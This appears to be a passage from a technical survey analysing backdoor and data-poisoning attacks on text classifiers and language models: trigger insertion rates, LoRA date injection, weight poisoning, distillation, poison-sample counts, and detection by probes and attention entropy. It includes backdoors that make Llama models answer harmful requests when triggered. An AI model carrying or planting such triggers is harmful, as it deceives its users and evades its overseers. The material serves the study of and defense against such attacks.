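He et al. inserted meaningless strings such as "mb" into 20% of all training texts, gave those texts the target label, and then fine-tuned BERT-base on the altered data. They used four datasets: SST-2 (target "negative"), AG News (news in four topics, target "sports"), OLID (offensive and harmless posts, target "not offensive") and QNLI (questions paired with sentences that may or may not contain the answer, target "entailment", meaning that the sentence does).

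| Dataset | Training texts | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned model | Clean accuracy, poisoned model | Attack success, unpoisoned model | Attack success, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 92.4% | 92.5% | 9.0% | 100.0% |
| OLID | 11,916 | 84.0% | 84.7% | 32.6% | 99.9% |
| AG News | 108,000 | 94.6% | 94.5% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| QNLI | 100,000 | 91.4% | 91.2% | 5.4% | 100.0% |

The backdoor worked almost every time, and clean accuracy barely changed. The results for poisoned models are averages over three runs. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was at most half a point, so the small differences in accuracy mean little.

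The column for the unpoisoned model shows how much of the success rate would have occurred without poisoning. On OLID, a model fine-tuned without the trigger strings still classified a third of the triggered offensive posts as harmless. Its overall error rate on clean data was only 16%, so it evidently missed offensive posts more often than it wrongly flagged harmless ones. Poisoning therefore added 67 percentage points to the success rate on OLID and 99 on AG News, although the final rates are the same.

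This is good evidence that the planted examples cause the backdoor, but the conditions favored the attack. He and colleagues inserted one, three or five trigger strings into each poisoned text, chosen at random from a list of five. SST-2 sentences average only about 11 words, so some poisoned sentences had nearly one trigger for every two ordinary words. The poisoned 20% of SST-2 was about 13,500 sentences, compared with 100 reviews in the film-review example. The experiment can't show whether one trigger per text would have been enough, or how far the poison rate could fall before the backdoor failed.

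### A date in correctly labelled texts

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, came closer to testing a single insertion, and they left the labels correct. They studied LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. Where the original model has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

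W + BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million weights, whereas LoRA adjusts 2,000 at rank 1 and 128,000 at rank 64.

In the main demonstration, the researchers put one date, such as "2014-09-25", at a random position in every IMDB training review of one class. They fine-tuned at rank 64 and then added a date to all 25,000 test reviews, whatever their class.

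| Model | Reviews predicted as class 0 | Reviews predicted as class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date in all class 0 training reviews | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date in all class 1 training reviews | 512 | 24,488 |

These counts put a lower limit on the attack success rate. The test set has 12,500 reviews of each class. With the class 0 date, at most 314 class 1 reviews kept their correct label, so the success rate was at least 97.5%. With the class 1 date, the success rate was at least 95.9% by the same calculation.

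That result is striking for correctly labelled data, since earlier calculations gave a clean-label trigger only a modest weight. But the token here isn't rare. When every review of one class has a date and no other review does, the absence of a date also predicts the label perfectly. If the two classes are the same size and a share s of one class carries the token, the other class makes up 1/(2 − s) of the reviews without it. A classifier that uses only the token is then right on (1 + s)/2 of the training set.

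| Share of one class with the token | Share of unmarked reviews in the other class | Training accuracy from the token alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% ("mb" in the film reviews) | 50.5% | 51% |
| 25% | 57.1% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the date can replace the task features entirely, and once the model has learned the date, little error remains to push it to learn sentiment. A model that relied on the date alone would put every undated review in the other class and score 50% on clean text, which any developer would notice. In the top row, the token is also one-sided, but the model has to learn sentiment to fit the other 99% of the reviews.

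The "single token" is usually several tokens, because most models split up a date. The inserted dates also generally differed from one review to the next, so the model must have learned something closer to "contains a date in this format". Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried using the same date throughout, as well as country names and HTML tags. They report that the vulnerability persisted in all these variants, wherever the insertion appeared in the text. The HTML tags are the most realistic variant, because a faulty script could easily leave markup in the texts from one source.

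### Injection share and LoRA rank

The study also covers lower injection shares, but its measure is easy to misread. The researchers made a marked test set, in which the token appears only with its own class, as in training, and a clean test set without the token. They defined "accuracy degradation" as the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on the marked set minus that on the clean set. In the marked set, the token always indicates the correct answer, so a model that relies on it scores higher there.

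This gain has a ceiling. Let s be the share of the class's test texts that carry the token, C the number of classes, and e the share of that class's clean texts that the model gets wrong. A model that follows the token every time gains

s × e / C

because the token can only correct texts that the model would otherwise have mislabelled. The largest possible gain is s/C, when e is 100%. The table compares this limit with results for the smallest model, Snowflake's arctic-embed-xs, which has 22 million parameters. In these runs, half of one class's texts carried dates, and the dates amounted to 10% of each marked text's original length.

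| Dataset | Classes | Largest possible gain (points) | Gain at rank 1 | Gain at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 25.0 | 20.1 | 7.0 |
| Financial Classification | 3 | 16.7 | 0 | 5.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| Bias in Bios | 28 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |

The CommonSenseQA gain is at its maximum, which requires the model to get that class wrong on practically every clean text and right whenever the dates are present. For that label, the model had learned the dates and nothing useful about the task. On IMDB at rank 1, the gain was 20.1 points out of a possible 25, so the model mislabelled at least 80% of that class's clean reviews.

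Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that higher ranks make models more robust against heavy injection, because the gain on IMDB shrinks as the rank rises. But the gain may also shrink because a model that classifies clean reviews better has fewer mistakes for the token to correct, even if it still predicts the token's label every time. Llama-3-8B gained between 0.8 and 1.0 points on IMDB at all four ranks. A model with 4% errors on the marked class could gain at most 1 point, so Llama-3-8B could have gained this little even if it relied completely on the dates.

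Longer training supports this reading. For the smallest model, the gap between rank 1 and rank 64 on IMDB shrank from 13 points after 500 steps to 0.9 points after 30,000, which suggests that the rank 1 model had mainly been undertrained. Testing the token on texts from other classes would separate the two explanations, as it did in the main demonstration.

When each text contained only one date, the researchers found the opposite trend, with higher ranks increasing the gain for the smallest model on IMDB. In a larger model of the same family, the gain also rose with rank for country names (0.7 points at rank 1, 3.0 at rank 64) and HTML tags (0.7 and 2.8), but fell slightly for dates (4.2 and 3.6). These results don't establish a general effect of rank. The problem also doesn't require LoRA, because full fine-tuning on IMDB produced gains too, from 1.5 points for one model to 14.8 for another.

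The effect of injection share is ambiguous for the same reason. The gain rose as more of the class's texts carried the token, but the maximum possible gain also rises in proportion to that share. A model that responded to the token identically in every run would gain four times as much at a share of 100% as at 25%. We would therefore expect the published trend whether or not larger shares strengthen the shortcut.

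### How common the trigger is

In an appendix, He and colleagues replaced their rare trigger strings with words of medium and high frequency, and the attack worked about as well. Common words should make poor triggers, since clean texts contradict their link with the target label. On SST-2, the attack success rate was 100.0% for the rare and medium-frequency words and 99.1% for the common ones. Clean accuracy was 92.3% with rare words, 92.4% with medium-frequency words and 91.9% with common words. (The two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped.) On QNLI, success was 99.7% at all three frequencies.

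Rarity was therefore unnecessary in this experiment, probably because the poison rate was high. If a word appeared in 4,000 clean sentences, half of them negative, and in all 13,470 poisoned SST-2 sentences, 88.6% of its occurrences would be negative. With 100 poisoned reviews, the share was 51.2%. He and colleagues also inserted several words in many of the texts, and a combination of common words can be rare. An experiment would have to vary the frequency of a single inserted word at much lower poison rates to show when frequency begins to matter.

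Rarity matters more once the poisoning is over and somebody continues to train the model on clean data. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, studied an attacker who publishes a backdoored version of BERT, which a user then fine-tunes on unpoisoned texts. They analysed what one fine-tuning step does to the backdoor. Let L_P be the loss on triggered texts, with the target label counted as correct, and L_FT the user's loss on clean texts. A step of size η changes L_P by approximately

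−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, L_P rises, and the backdoor weakens. Using a rare token such as "mb" limits this weakening, because clean texts that lack the token give its vector no gradient, so fine-tuning leaves the vector almost unchanged. But fine-tuning does change the rest of the network, which may then respond differently to that vector.

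For the experiment, they inserted one rare string into each triggered SST-2 sentence, with positive as the target. An ordinary BERT model had an attack success rate of 4.2% and a clean accuracy of 92.9%. Models poisoned in the simplest way, by training on triggered examples, gave the following results after the user's fine-tuning on clean SST-2 sentences:

| Data used for the poisoning | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
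|---|---|---|
| SST-2 itself | 100% | 91.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 100% | 90.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 100% | 91.4% |
| IMDB reviews | 14.5% | 83.1% |

In three of the four cases, three passes over tens of thousands of clean sentences did not remove the backdoor at all. In the fourth it almost disappeared, but clean accuracy fell by ten points, so that round of poisoning seems to have damaged the model generally. Two methods designed to withstand fine-tuning kept the attack's success rate at 99.8% or above in all four cases. Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings because they expected fine-tuning to overwrite a link with a common word. These SST-2 results show that a rare trigger can survive fine-tuning, but they include no common word for comparison, so they don't establish that rarity is the reason.

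*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that earlier poisoned weights "can be easily erased or detected". It also found that one trigger is less effective in long texts such as IMDB reviews, and that inserting a trigger every ten words made performance similar to that on SST-2. Kurita and colleagues had already used more triggers in longer texts. They inserted one string into SST-2 sentences, three into social-media posts averaging 32 words and 30 into email chains averaging 328, which is roughly one per 11 words each time. A single insertion can still work in a long text, as the IMDB date experiment shows.

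Distillation has the opposite effect on rare triggers. It trains a small "student" model to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) asked whether a backdoor passes from teacher to student when the training texts are clean. They worked with models that generate text, and the backdoors in their first experiment made Llama 2 answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

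The six backdoored teachers had attack success rates between 10.3% and 93.3%. None of their students exceeded 5.7%, and for half of the attacks the student's success rate was no higher than the rate at which it misbehaved without a trigger. The teacher at 93.3% had a student at 2.0%. De Muri and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the triggers, whose tokens occurred in about 1% or less of the instructions used for distillation, so the students had few or no examples of the teacher's response to them.

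They then built backdoors whose triggers combined several tokens that are individually common. Up to about 60% of these students' responses to triggered requests were harmful. To test whether token frequency was responsible, the researchers removed every distillation example that contained any of the trigger tokens, then added the examples back in stages. The more they added back, the more strongly the student acquired the backdoor. Because the teacher and the trigger stayed the same throughout, this is better evidence than a comparison between different attacks. However, the training set apparently also grew as they added examples back, so part of the effect could come from having more data.

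Not every student learned a precise trigger. One Qwen student produced harmful responses to 63.3% of triggered requests, but also to 45.3% of ordinary ones, so a large part of the damage was a general loss of its safety training. The backdoor transferred more precisely when it made the model respond in French. The students in three pairs of models responded in French in 50% to 69% of triggered cases and in less than 4% of the others.

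The fine-tuning and distillation results have the same explanation. A rare token hardly occurs in clean data, so training on that data does little to create or remove the token's link to a label. A backdoored model keeps the link after fine-tuning because few examples contradict it, while a student model, which starts without the link, has few examples to learn it from.

### The number of poisoned examples

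In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger clean dataset dilutes the poison, so that an attacker needs more poisoned examples. They used language models that generate text, training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish. They trained every combination from three random starts, for a total of 72 models.

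The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as a working backdoor. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a backdoor.

| Model size | Clean training text | Share of training tokens in the 250 poisoned documents |
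|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | about 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | about 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20 without a corresponding loss of effect. Model size and the amount of clean text rose together in the main comparison, so the larger model's greater ability to learn from few examples could have offset the effect of dilution, as Souly and colleagues note. The extra runs on half and double the usual text are a better control because model size stayed the same, and the number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their share. But these runs cover only a fourfold range in the amount of text and only the two smaller models.

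A second series of experiments used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The poison rate varied from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, runs had similar success rates, even though the low-rate runs had processed far more clean text. When many poisoned examples shared a batch (the group of texts used for one gradient step), the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate steps, so putting many examples into one step wastes some of them.

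Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the amount of harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For every poisoned example, the training set also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The model could therefore learn from direct contrasts between requests with and without the trigger, and adding poisoned examples also added more of these contrasts.

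The figure of 250 documents can't be used to estimate how many examples it takes to make a text classifier change its label. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, most of them gibberish that the model learned to predict one token at a time, whereas a labelled review supplies only one label. A language model also has to learn a whole new behaviour, generating gibberish, while a classifier only has to shift one score. The first difference could raise the number of examples a classifier needs, and the second could lower it.

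The results closest to classification suggest numbers of a similar order. Dai and Chen's 15-word sentence worked with only 100 poisoned reviews. Souly and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) in which 100 poisoned examples made T5, a model that turns one text into another, treat chosen phrases as negative. These results don't show whether the number stays constant for classifiers. A researcher could test this by keeping 100 poisoned reviews and increasing the clean set from, say, 10,000 to a million. The capacity argument given earlier predicts little change, while the theory based on poison share predicts a gradual weakening.

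### Triggers without a telltale word

A link with the target label doesn't have to run through one word. In another attack that He and colleagues tested, software rewrote each poisoned text to fit a sentence structure that is rare in the training data, with a subordinate clause at the start. The words in these sentences are ordinary ones. At a poison rate of 20%, the attack success rate was between 95.9% and 99.9% on the four datasets. The researchers also lowered the poison rate for this attack, which they did not do for inserted words:

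| Poison rate (whole training set) | Poisoned SST-2 sentences | Attack success on SST-2 | Poisoned QNLI pairs | Attack success on QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpoisoned model) | 0 | 16.9% | 0 | 3.9% |
| 1% | about 670 | 75.6% | 1,000 | 87.1% |
| 5% | about 3,400 | 91.1% | 5,000 | 96.1% |
| 10% | about 6,700 | 93.4% | 10,000 | 98.0% |
| 20% | about 13,500 | 95.9% | 20,000 | 99.1% |

Most of the increase in success rate had occurred by 1% poisoning, and the next 12,800 poisoned SST-2 sentences added only 20 points. Each training set had a fixed size, so the number of poisoned texts and their share rose together, and the table can't show which of the two mattered.

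These success rates partly reflect damage to the texts. In one published example, the software turned praise for "a charming and often affecting journey" into "when he 's charming, he 's charming". If a rewrite removes the opinion, the model has fewer task features to overcome, and the original label may no longer be right. On OLID, an unpoisoned model called 59.0% of the rewritten offensive posts "not offensive", compared with 32.6% of those with inserted strings. Some rewrites were probably no longer offensive, in which case the success rate counts correct answers as successful attacks.

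Structural triggers overlap with word triggers, because certain structures call for certain words. Sentences that open with a subordinate clause, for instance, tend to contain "when" or "if". He and colleagues found that the rewritten sentences visibly changed the z-scores of individual words in SST-2, even though no single word served as the trigger.

BITE, an attack by Yan, Gupta and Ren, spreads the correlation over many ordinary words and keeps the labels correct. Each word becomes somewhat more common in texts with the target label, and the classifier gives that label more often to texts that contain several of them. In the reported experiments, BITE worked better on four classification datasets than the earlier attacks it was compared with. This is unsurprising given the hand calculation, because a word-count classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text. Four words that are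 each twice as common under the target label together multiply the odds of that label by 16, although no single word is one-sided enough to attract attention.

Writing style can also serve as a trigger. In *Kallima* (2022), Xiaoyi Chen, Dong and colleagues used style triggers in correctly labelled texts. Another group, He and colleagues, tried to reproduce the attack but found no public code and got no reply when they enquired. The evidence for style triggers in correctly labelled texts is therefore harder to check than the evidence for inserted words, which anyone can add to a public dataset.

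These attacks show that a rare token is one of several features that can carry a spurious correlation. It is convenient for research because everybody can agree on which texts contain it. When the pattern is a style or a set of words slightly skewed toward one label, a researcher first has to decide how much of it counts as the trigger, and the measured success rate depends on that decision.

### Planted tokens and real datasets

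A planted token is much simpler than the words in an ordinary dataset. The researcher decides which texts receive it, usually at random within a class, so nothing else in those texts predicts where it will appear. In real reviews, related words tend to occur together. If the name of a film's hero appears only in negative reviews, those reviews probably also mention the actor, the setting and the same plot hole. A model can fit the labels using any of these, and may give the name very little weight. Researchers cannot predict from an experiment with "mb" how a model will divide the weight among such words.

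Planted links are also cleaner. In most of these experiments, every training text with the token had the target label. Mateos Salles and colleagues checked how common such tokens are in the four datasets before they added anything. They computed each token's conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty about the label that remains once a text is known to contain the token:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

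Here each p is the share of the token's texts that have a given label. With two labels, a token split evenly between them has an entropy of 1 bit, "excellent" (80% positive) has 0.72, and "mb" has 0. Almost no token in the four datasets had a low value. A naturally occurring word with the statistics of "mb" would be an anomaly there, so we can learn little from planted tokens about how often ordinary classifiers have a comparable weakness.

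The entropy check left out tokens found in fewer than 50 texts. Without that cut-off, the results would have filled up with words that are one-sided by chance, but it also hides any real link at low frequencies, such as a fragment of page code that one website left in 20 negative reviews. Experiments that plant a token in a text classifier's training data have mostly used more than 20 examples. Dai and Chen used at least 50 reviews. He and colleagues published low-rate results only for SST-2 and QNLI, where the minimum was about 670 sentences. If they also applied their lowest rate to OLID, the number there was about 120 posts.

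## When the trigger is learned and where the model stores it

Researchers test a model repeatedly during training to find out when it learns the link between a trigger and its label. They also examine or alter the activity inside the network to find out where the model stores that link. Two papers about classifiers seem to contradict each other on when the link is learned.

### Two findings about learning order

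Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that image networks fit poisoned examples before clean ones. They trained a network from random weights on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In all nine attacks they tested, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and in six it was almost zero after two epochs. For the trigger from *BadNets*, the loss fell faster at a poison rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%. They argue that networks fit poisoned images sooner because a trigger has an explicit link to one label, whereas clean data include difficult images that take many epochs to fit.

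Zhu, Qin and colleagues, in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), found the opposite order. They trained RoBERTa on film-review sentences from SST-2, some of which contained meaningless words such as "cf" and "bb". Clean accuracy rose first and the attack success rate followed. The same order shows up in separate runs of different lengths with two other triggers, an inserted sentence and a rewriting of the text in biblical style:

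| Epochs | Clean accuracy (inserted sentence) | Attack success (inserted sentence) | Clean accuracy (biblical style) | Attack success (biblical style) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 35.2% | 93.8% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 99.9% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| 15 | 94.6% | 100.0% | 94.3% | 87.3% |

After one epoch, the model trained with the inserted sentence was within about four points of its final accuracy but had only a third of its final success rate. The order is less clear for the biblical style because some of the 61.8% may come from the rewriting itself, which can remove the opinion from a sentence. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was also four times as high for the style runs, so the two triggers can't be compared epoch by epoch.

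Zhu and colleagues also plotted the vectors that the network computed for whole sentences. They used t-SNE, which draws long vectors as points on a plane and is designed to keep neighbours together. Early in training, negative sentences with an inserted trigger word overlapped with the same sentences without it. Later, the sentences with triggers formed four clusters, one for each trigger word. Such plots distort distances, but the pattern here agrees with the success rates.

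This order of learning may not be specific to backdoors. In another experiment, the researchers mixed 6,920 film-review sentences with 464 news texts and trained one model on both tasks. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 93.7% on the film reviews and from 92.8% to 83.9% on the news texts. The model seems to have learned the news task more slowly, perhaps because news texts made up only 6% of the mixture. Sorting news could also be the harder task, and reversing the proportions would help separate the two explanations.

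### What differs between the experiments

| | Li and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Image network with random starting weights | RoBERTa, pretrained on text |
| Poison rate | 10% in the main comparison | 2.5% to 20% in a separate test |
| Learning rate | 0.1 on CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 with LoRA, 0.00002 or less with full fine-tuning |
| Measure | Average loss on training images | Accuracy and attack success on test texts |

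Poison rate affects the speed of learning in both papers, but it probably doesn't explain the reversal. Zhu and colleagues raised the rate for inserted words from 2.5% to 12.5%, which is higher than the rate in Li and colleagues' main comparison, but attack success rose only from 10.2% to 14.5%. They used their most restricted form of training for this test, so the effect might be larger with ordinary fine-tuning. The rate mattered more for a trigger based on sentence structure, where success rose from 42.1% at 10% poisoning to 65.9% at 20%.

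Zhu and colleagues suggest pretraining as the explanation. They fine-tuned VGG16, an image network pretrained on a large photograph collection, on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. With a small patch as the trigger and a learning rate of 0.0005, the network mostly learned to recognise the objects during the first few epochs. Li and colleagues found the opposite order on the same dataset, but the two experiments differed in network, pretraining and learning rate. When the trigger was instead a pattern blended into the whole image, neither a lower learning rate nor fewer epochs kept the network from learning it.

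Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) made a more direct comparison in *Setting the Trap* by applying Li and colleagues' method to RoBERTa. The method pushes an example's loss back up whenever it falls below a threshold, then collects the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10, every image that Li and colleagues collected was poisoned. On text, with the same threshold, only 2.1% of the collected examples were poisoned after one epoch, 11.7% after five and 13.5% after ten. If this test used the 5% poison rate of the paper's other experiments, poisoned texts were underrepresented among the collected examples after one epoch and overrepresented later, which fits a model that learns the task before the trigger. With higher thresholds, the share after one epoch was about 5%, so the early scarcity depends on the threshold.

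Without the step that pushes losses up, the low loss of poisoned images also stands out only briefly. After 20 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10, many clean images had a low loss too, so only 26% of the lowest-loss images were poisoned, though this was still above the 10% in the whole training set.

Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the order to capacity, meaning how much a model can learn. They generated all the trainable weights from a small intermediate layer and made that layer narrower. In one test on SST-2, reducing it from 32 numbers to 4 cut attack success from 97% to 8%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. But a narrow layer may not limit what the model can represent, because training also adjusts the weights that expand the layer into the full set. Even a single number, multiplied by a freely chosen list, can produce any combination of trainable weights. A narrower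 layer does change how quickly those weights move, since each receives contributions from fewer numbers. Attack success may therefore have dropped because training was slower, as with a lower learning rate.

The size of the network doesn't explain this either. Li and colleagues' image network has far fewer weights than RoBERTa, yet it learned the trigger first.

### How both orders can occur

The logistic regression from the hand calculation can produce either order. Suppose that a share π of all reviews are favourable ones that contain "mb" and carry the negative label. The task features have a value of v in favourable reviews and −v in unfavourable ones, while "mb" has a value of 1 wherever it occurs. At the start of training every residual is 0.5 in size, so the contributions to a review's score grow at these speeds:

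- trigger: π/2
- task features: v²(1 − 2π)/2

The factor 1 − 2π is the share of clean reviews, 1 − π, which strengthen the task features, minus the share of poisoned reviews, π, which weaken them. A high v represents a pretrained network, in which praise and complaint are easy to tell apart from the start, while a low v represents a network with random weights, which has hardly any useful task features.

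| Poison rate (whole set) | Value of task features | Which grows faster at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Task features, 98 times as fast |
| 10% | 1 | Task features, 8 times as fast |
| 1% | 0.1 | About equal |
| 10% | 0.1 | Trigger, 12.5 times as fast |

At the same 10% poison rate, the order depends on how easily the network can extract the task features, which Hermann and colleagues call availability. A real network improves its features during training, so v would not stay fixed, but the calculation shows that the two findings need not conflict.

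Measuring attack success exaggerates how much later the model learns the trigger than the task. An attack succeeds only when the trigger outweighs the task features, so the trigger's weight can grow for a long time before any attack succeeds. In the first row of the table, the weight of "mb" is already −2.8 by time 300, with the loss averaged over all reviews and time again measured as the number of steps times the step size. The success rate is still zero, because the task features add 4.6 to a favourable review's score, and the label flips only at about time 620. Clean accuracy, however, is perfect after the first step, since any positive weight on the task features classifies every clean review correctly. Researchers could avoid this exaggeration by recording how far the trigger lowers the probability of the correct label at each stage of training.

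Because the poisoned texts have wrong labels, their residuals stay large even after the network has learned the task. Gradient starvation alone therefore does not determine whether the network learns the trigger or the task first.

### What the lower layers carry

Tang and colleagues found that the order can change inside a single pretrained model. RoBERTa processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. The researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained a separate small classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer. They used SST-2 with the trigger "bb" and a poison rate of 5%.

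Probes on the lowest layers fitted the poisoned sentences within about 300 to 500 steps but did poorly on the clean ones. At 32 sentences per step, 300 steps include about 480 poisoned sentences. These probes learned the trigger before the task, even though the underlying model was pretrained and the learning rate was low. Probes on the higher layers, where sentiment is easier to read, could also learn the task. Because the poison rate and the pretrained model were the same throughout, this comparison is the best evidence that the order in which the trigger and the task are learned depends on how accessible the task features are.

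In the t-SNE plots, sentences with "bb" stood apart from clean sentences at every layer, so information about the trigger is not confined to the lower layers. The lower layers differ in having little usable information about sentiment, and positive and negative sentences were hard to tell apart there. Their sensitivity to "bb" is unsurprising, since the token has its own vector before the first layer. Probes on layers 0 to 4 also had very low loss on sentences poisoned with biblical style, which is more informative because no single token carries that trigger.

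A further experiment shows that this difference between the trigger and the task disappears at around layer 4. Tang and colleagues attached a small classifier, which they call a honeypot, to a low layer and let it learn the trigger. When training the main model, they gave less weight to examples that were easy for the honeypot to classify. The main model's attack success rate stayed below 10% with the honeypot at any layer from 0 to 3, but rose noticeably at layers 4 to 6. Those layers probably contain enough information about sentiment to make many clean texts easy for the honeypot too.

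The honeypot also gives a rough estimate of how long the trigger takes to learn. On SST-2, the attack success rate on the main model was still 100% when the honeypot had a head start of 200 steps, but 8.6% when it had 400. On IMDB, 200 steps were enough to protect the main model. These numbers fit the probe results, although they depend on a loss function that Tang and colleagues chose to make the honeypot concentrate on easy examples.

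### Where training stores the link

Before any poisoning, RoBERTa can distinguish "bb" from other strings, but there is no reason for it to treat "bb" as a sign of either label. Poisoning creates the backdoor by linking the token to the label. The probes don't show where that link is stored in an ordinary backdoored model, because RoBERTa's weights were frozen and the link could only form in the probe.

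Other experiments suggest that where the model stores the link depends on which weights training can change. In the date experiment by Mateos Salles and colleagues, the pretrained weights were also frozen, so the link had to form in the LoRA correction or in whatever new weights convert the model's output into a label. In full fine-tuning, the token's vector can change too.

Full fine-tuning generally changes the higher layers more than the lower ones. A network could therefore carry information about the trigger from the first layer but connect it to a label only near the last. To test this, a researcher could replace one layer of a backdoored model with the same layer from an unpoisoned model, then measure the attack success rate again. A large fall would mean that the backdoor depends on that layer, but only if clean accuracy stayed high. Otherwise, the mismatched layer could have damaged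 the whole network.

### Attention entropy

RoBERTa and most other current language models contain many attention heads, which pass information between tokens. To update a token, a head gives each token in the text a share of its attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and combines information from the tokens in those proportions. Mateos Salles and colleagues reasoned that a model that relies heavily on an injected token should concentrate its attention on that token. They measured concentration by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which they also used to measure uncertainty about a label, but here each p is the share of attention that one token receives. Entropy is highest, at log₂ n, when all n tokens receive equal shares, and zero when one token receives all the attention.

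Their published example comes from one head of their smallest model. The head's attention entropy was about 6.90 for a review with several injected dates, which is 91% of the 7.60 for a review from the other class without dates. If these values are in bits, the head's attention was as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 119 tokens in the first review and 193 in the second.

In every setting they examined, entropy for the class with injected tokens was below 95% of the other class's entropy. They propose this as a warning sign that a dataset may contain a spurious correlation. Elsewhere, the paper describes the sign as a drop below 95% of "baseline" entropy. This is a different test because the baseline has to come from a model or dataset known to be clean, while comparing classes requires only the suspect model.

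Entropy also depends on text length, which weakens the comparison between classes. With equal attention to every token, a 200-token review has an entropy of 7.64 bits and a 153-token review has 95% of that. If negative reviews were a quarter shorter than positive ones, the warning could appear without any shortcut. The dated review and its counterpart were different texts, so their gap of 0.7 bits could partly reflect length. Dividing each text's entropy by log₂ of its token count would correct for this, but comparing the same review with and without the injected token would be better.

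The method can also miss a trigger that is a single token. In a 200-token review, one token would need about 12% of a head's attention to lower the entropy to 95% of its maximum, if the rest were spread evenly. A token with 5% would receive ten times an equal share, but the entropy would still be almost 99% of the maximum. The published example contained several dates, each probably made up of several tokens, so it doesn't show how well the method detects one rare token.

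Low attention entropy is only correlational evidence that the model relies on the token. Attention determines how much information a head collects from each token, but later layers may not use that information. A head may also concentrate on a word like "excellent" because it is legitimate evidence for the label. Ablation tests reliance more directly by disabling part of the network and measuring what changes. A researcher could set the injected token's attention share to zero in selected heads, rescale the other shares and check whether the predicted label changes.

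### One rare token within a longer trigger

A model may also learn only part of the trigger that the attacker planted. In experiments from 2026, LoRA adapters (the small corrections that LoRA trains) learned only one rare token, called the anchor, from a longer trigger. The attack success rate was 1.00 for a trigger with such a token and 0.79 for one without.

We would expect this from the account of rare tokens. If the planted phrase is "one quiet mb evening", every word except "mb" also appears in clean reviews with other labels, so training can link the target label mostly to "mb".

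If anchors are common, testers could find some long triggers more easily than the number of possible phrases suggests. A search through single tokens would find "mb" without trying the whole phrase. It could still miss triggers made entirely of ordinary words, which can work quite well, with a success rate of 0.79. The compared triggers also differ in wording, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Inserting the anchor alone, and then the phrase without it, would isolate the anchor's effect.

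### Features that detect a trigger and features that cause the behaviour

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it, and they can switch it off to see how the model's output changes.

Studies from 2026 use this tool to separate features that detect a trigger from features that cause the resulting behaviour. One of them examined models for AG News and for SST-2, which is similar to the film-review example. The distinction matters because a feature that is active whenever "mb" appears might only detect the token. An unpoisoned model could have the same feature, so activity alone cannot identify the backdoor.

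Switching features off can distinguish three cases. If one feature at a time accounts for the effect, a sentiment classifier with a negative target label should behave as follows:

| What the feature does | Favourable reviews with "mb", feature off | Ordinary unfavourable reviews, feature off |
|---|---|---|
| Registers the token but does not affect the label | Still negative | Still negative |
| Connects the token to the negative label | Positive again | Still negative |
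| Represents negative sentiment in general | Positive again | Some become positive |

Measuring only attack success would not distinguish the last two rows. In a classifier, the trigger may well act through the same feature that complaints activate, because the model regularly assigns the target label to ordinary text. Findings from text generation may therefore not carry over to classifiers. A backdoor in a text generator can make it switch to another language or produce gibberish, and the features behind that behaviour may have little role in ordinary use.

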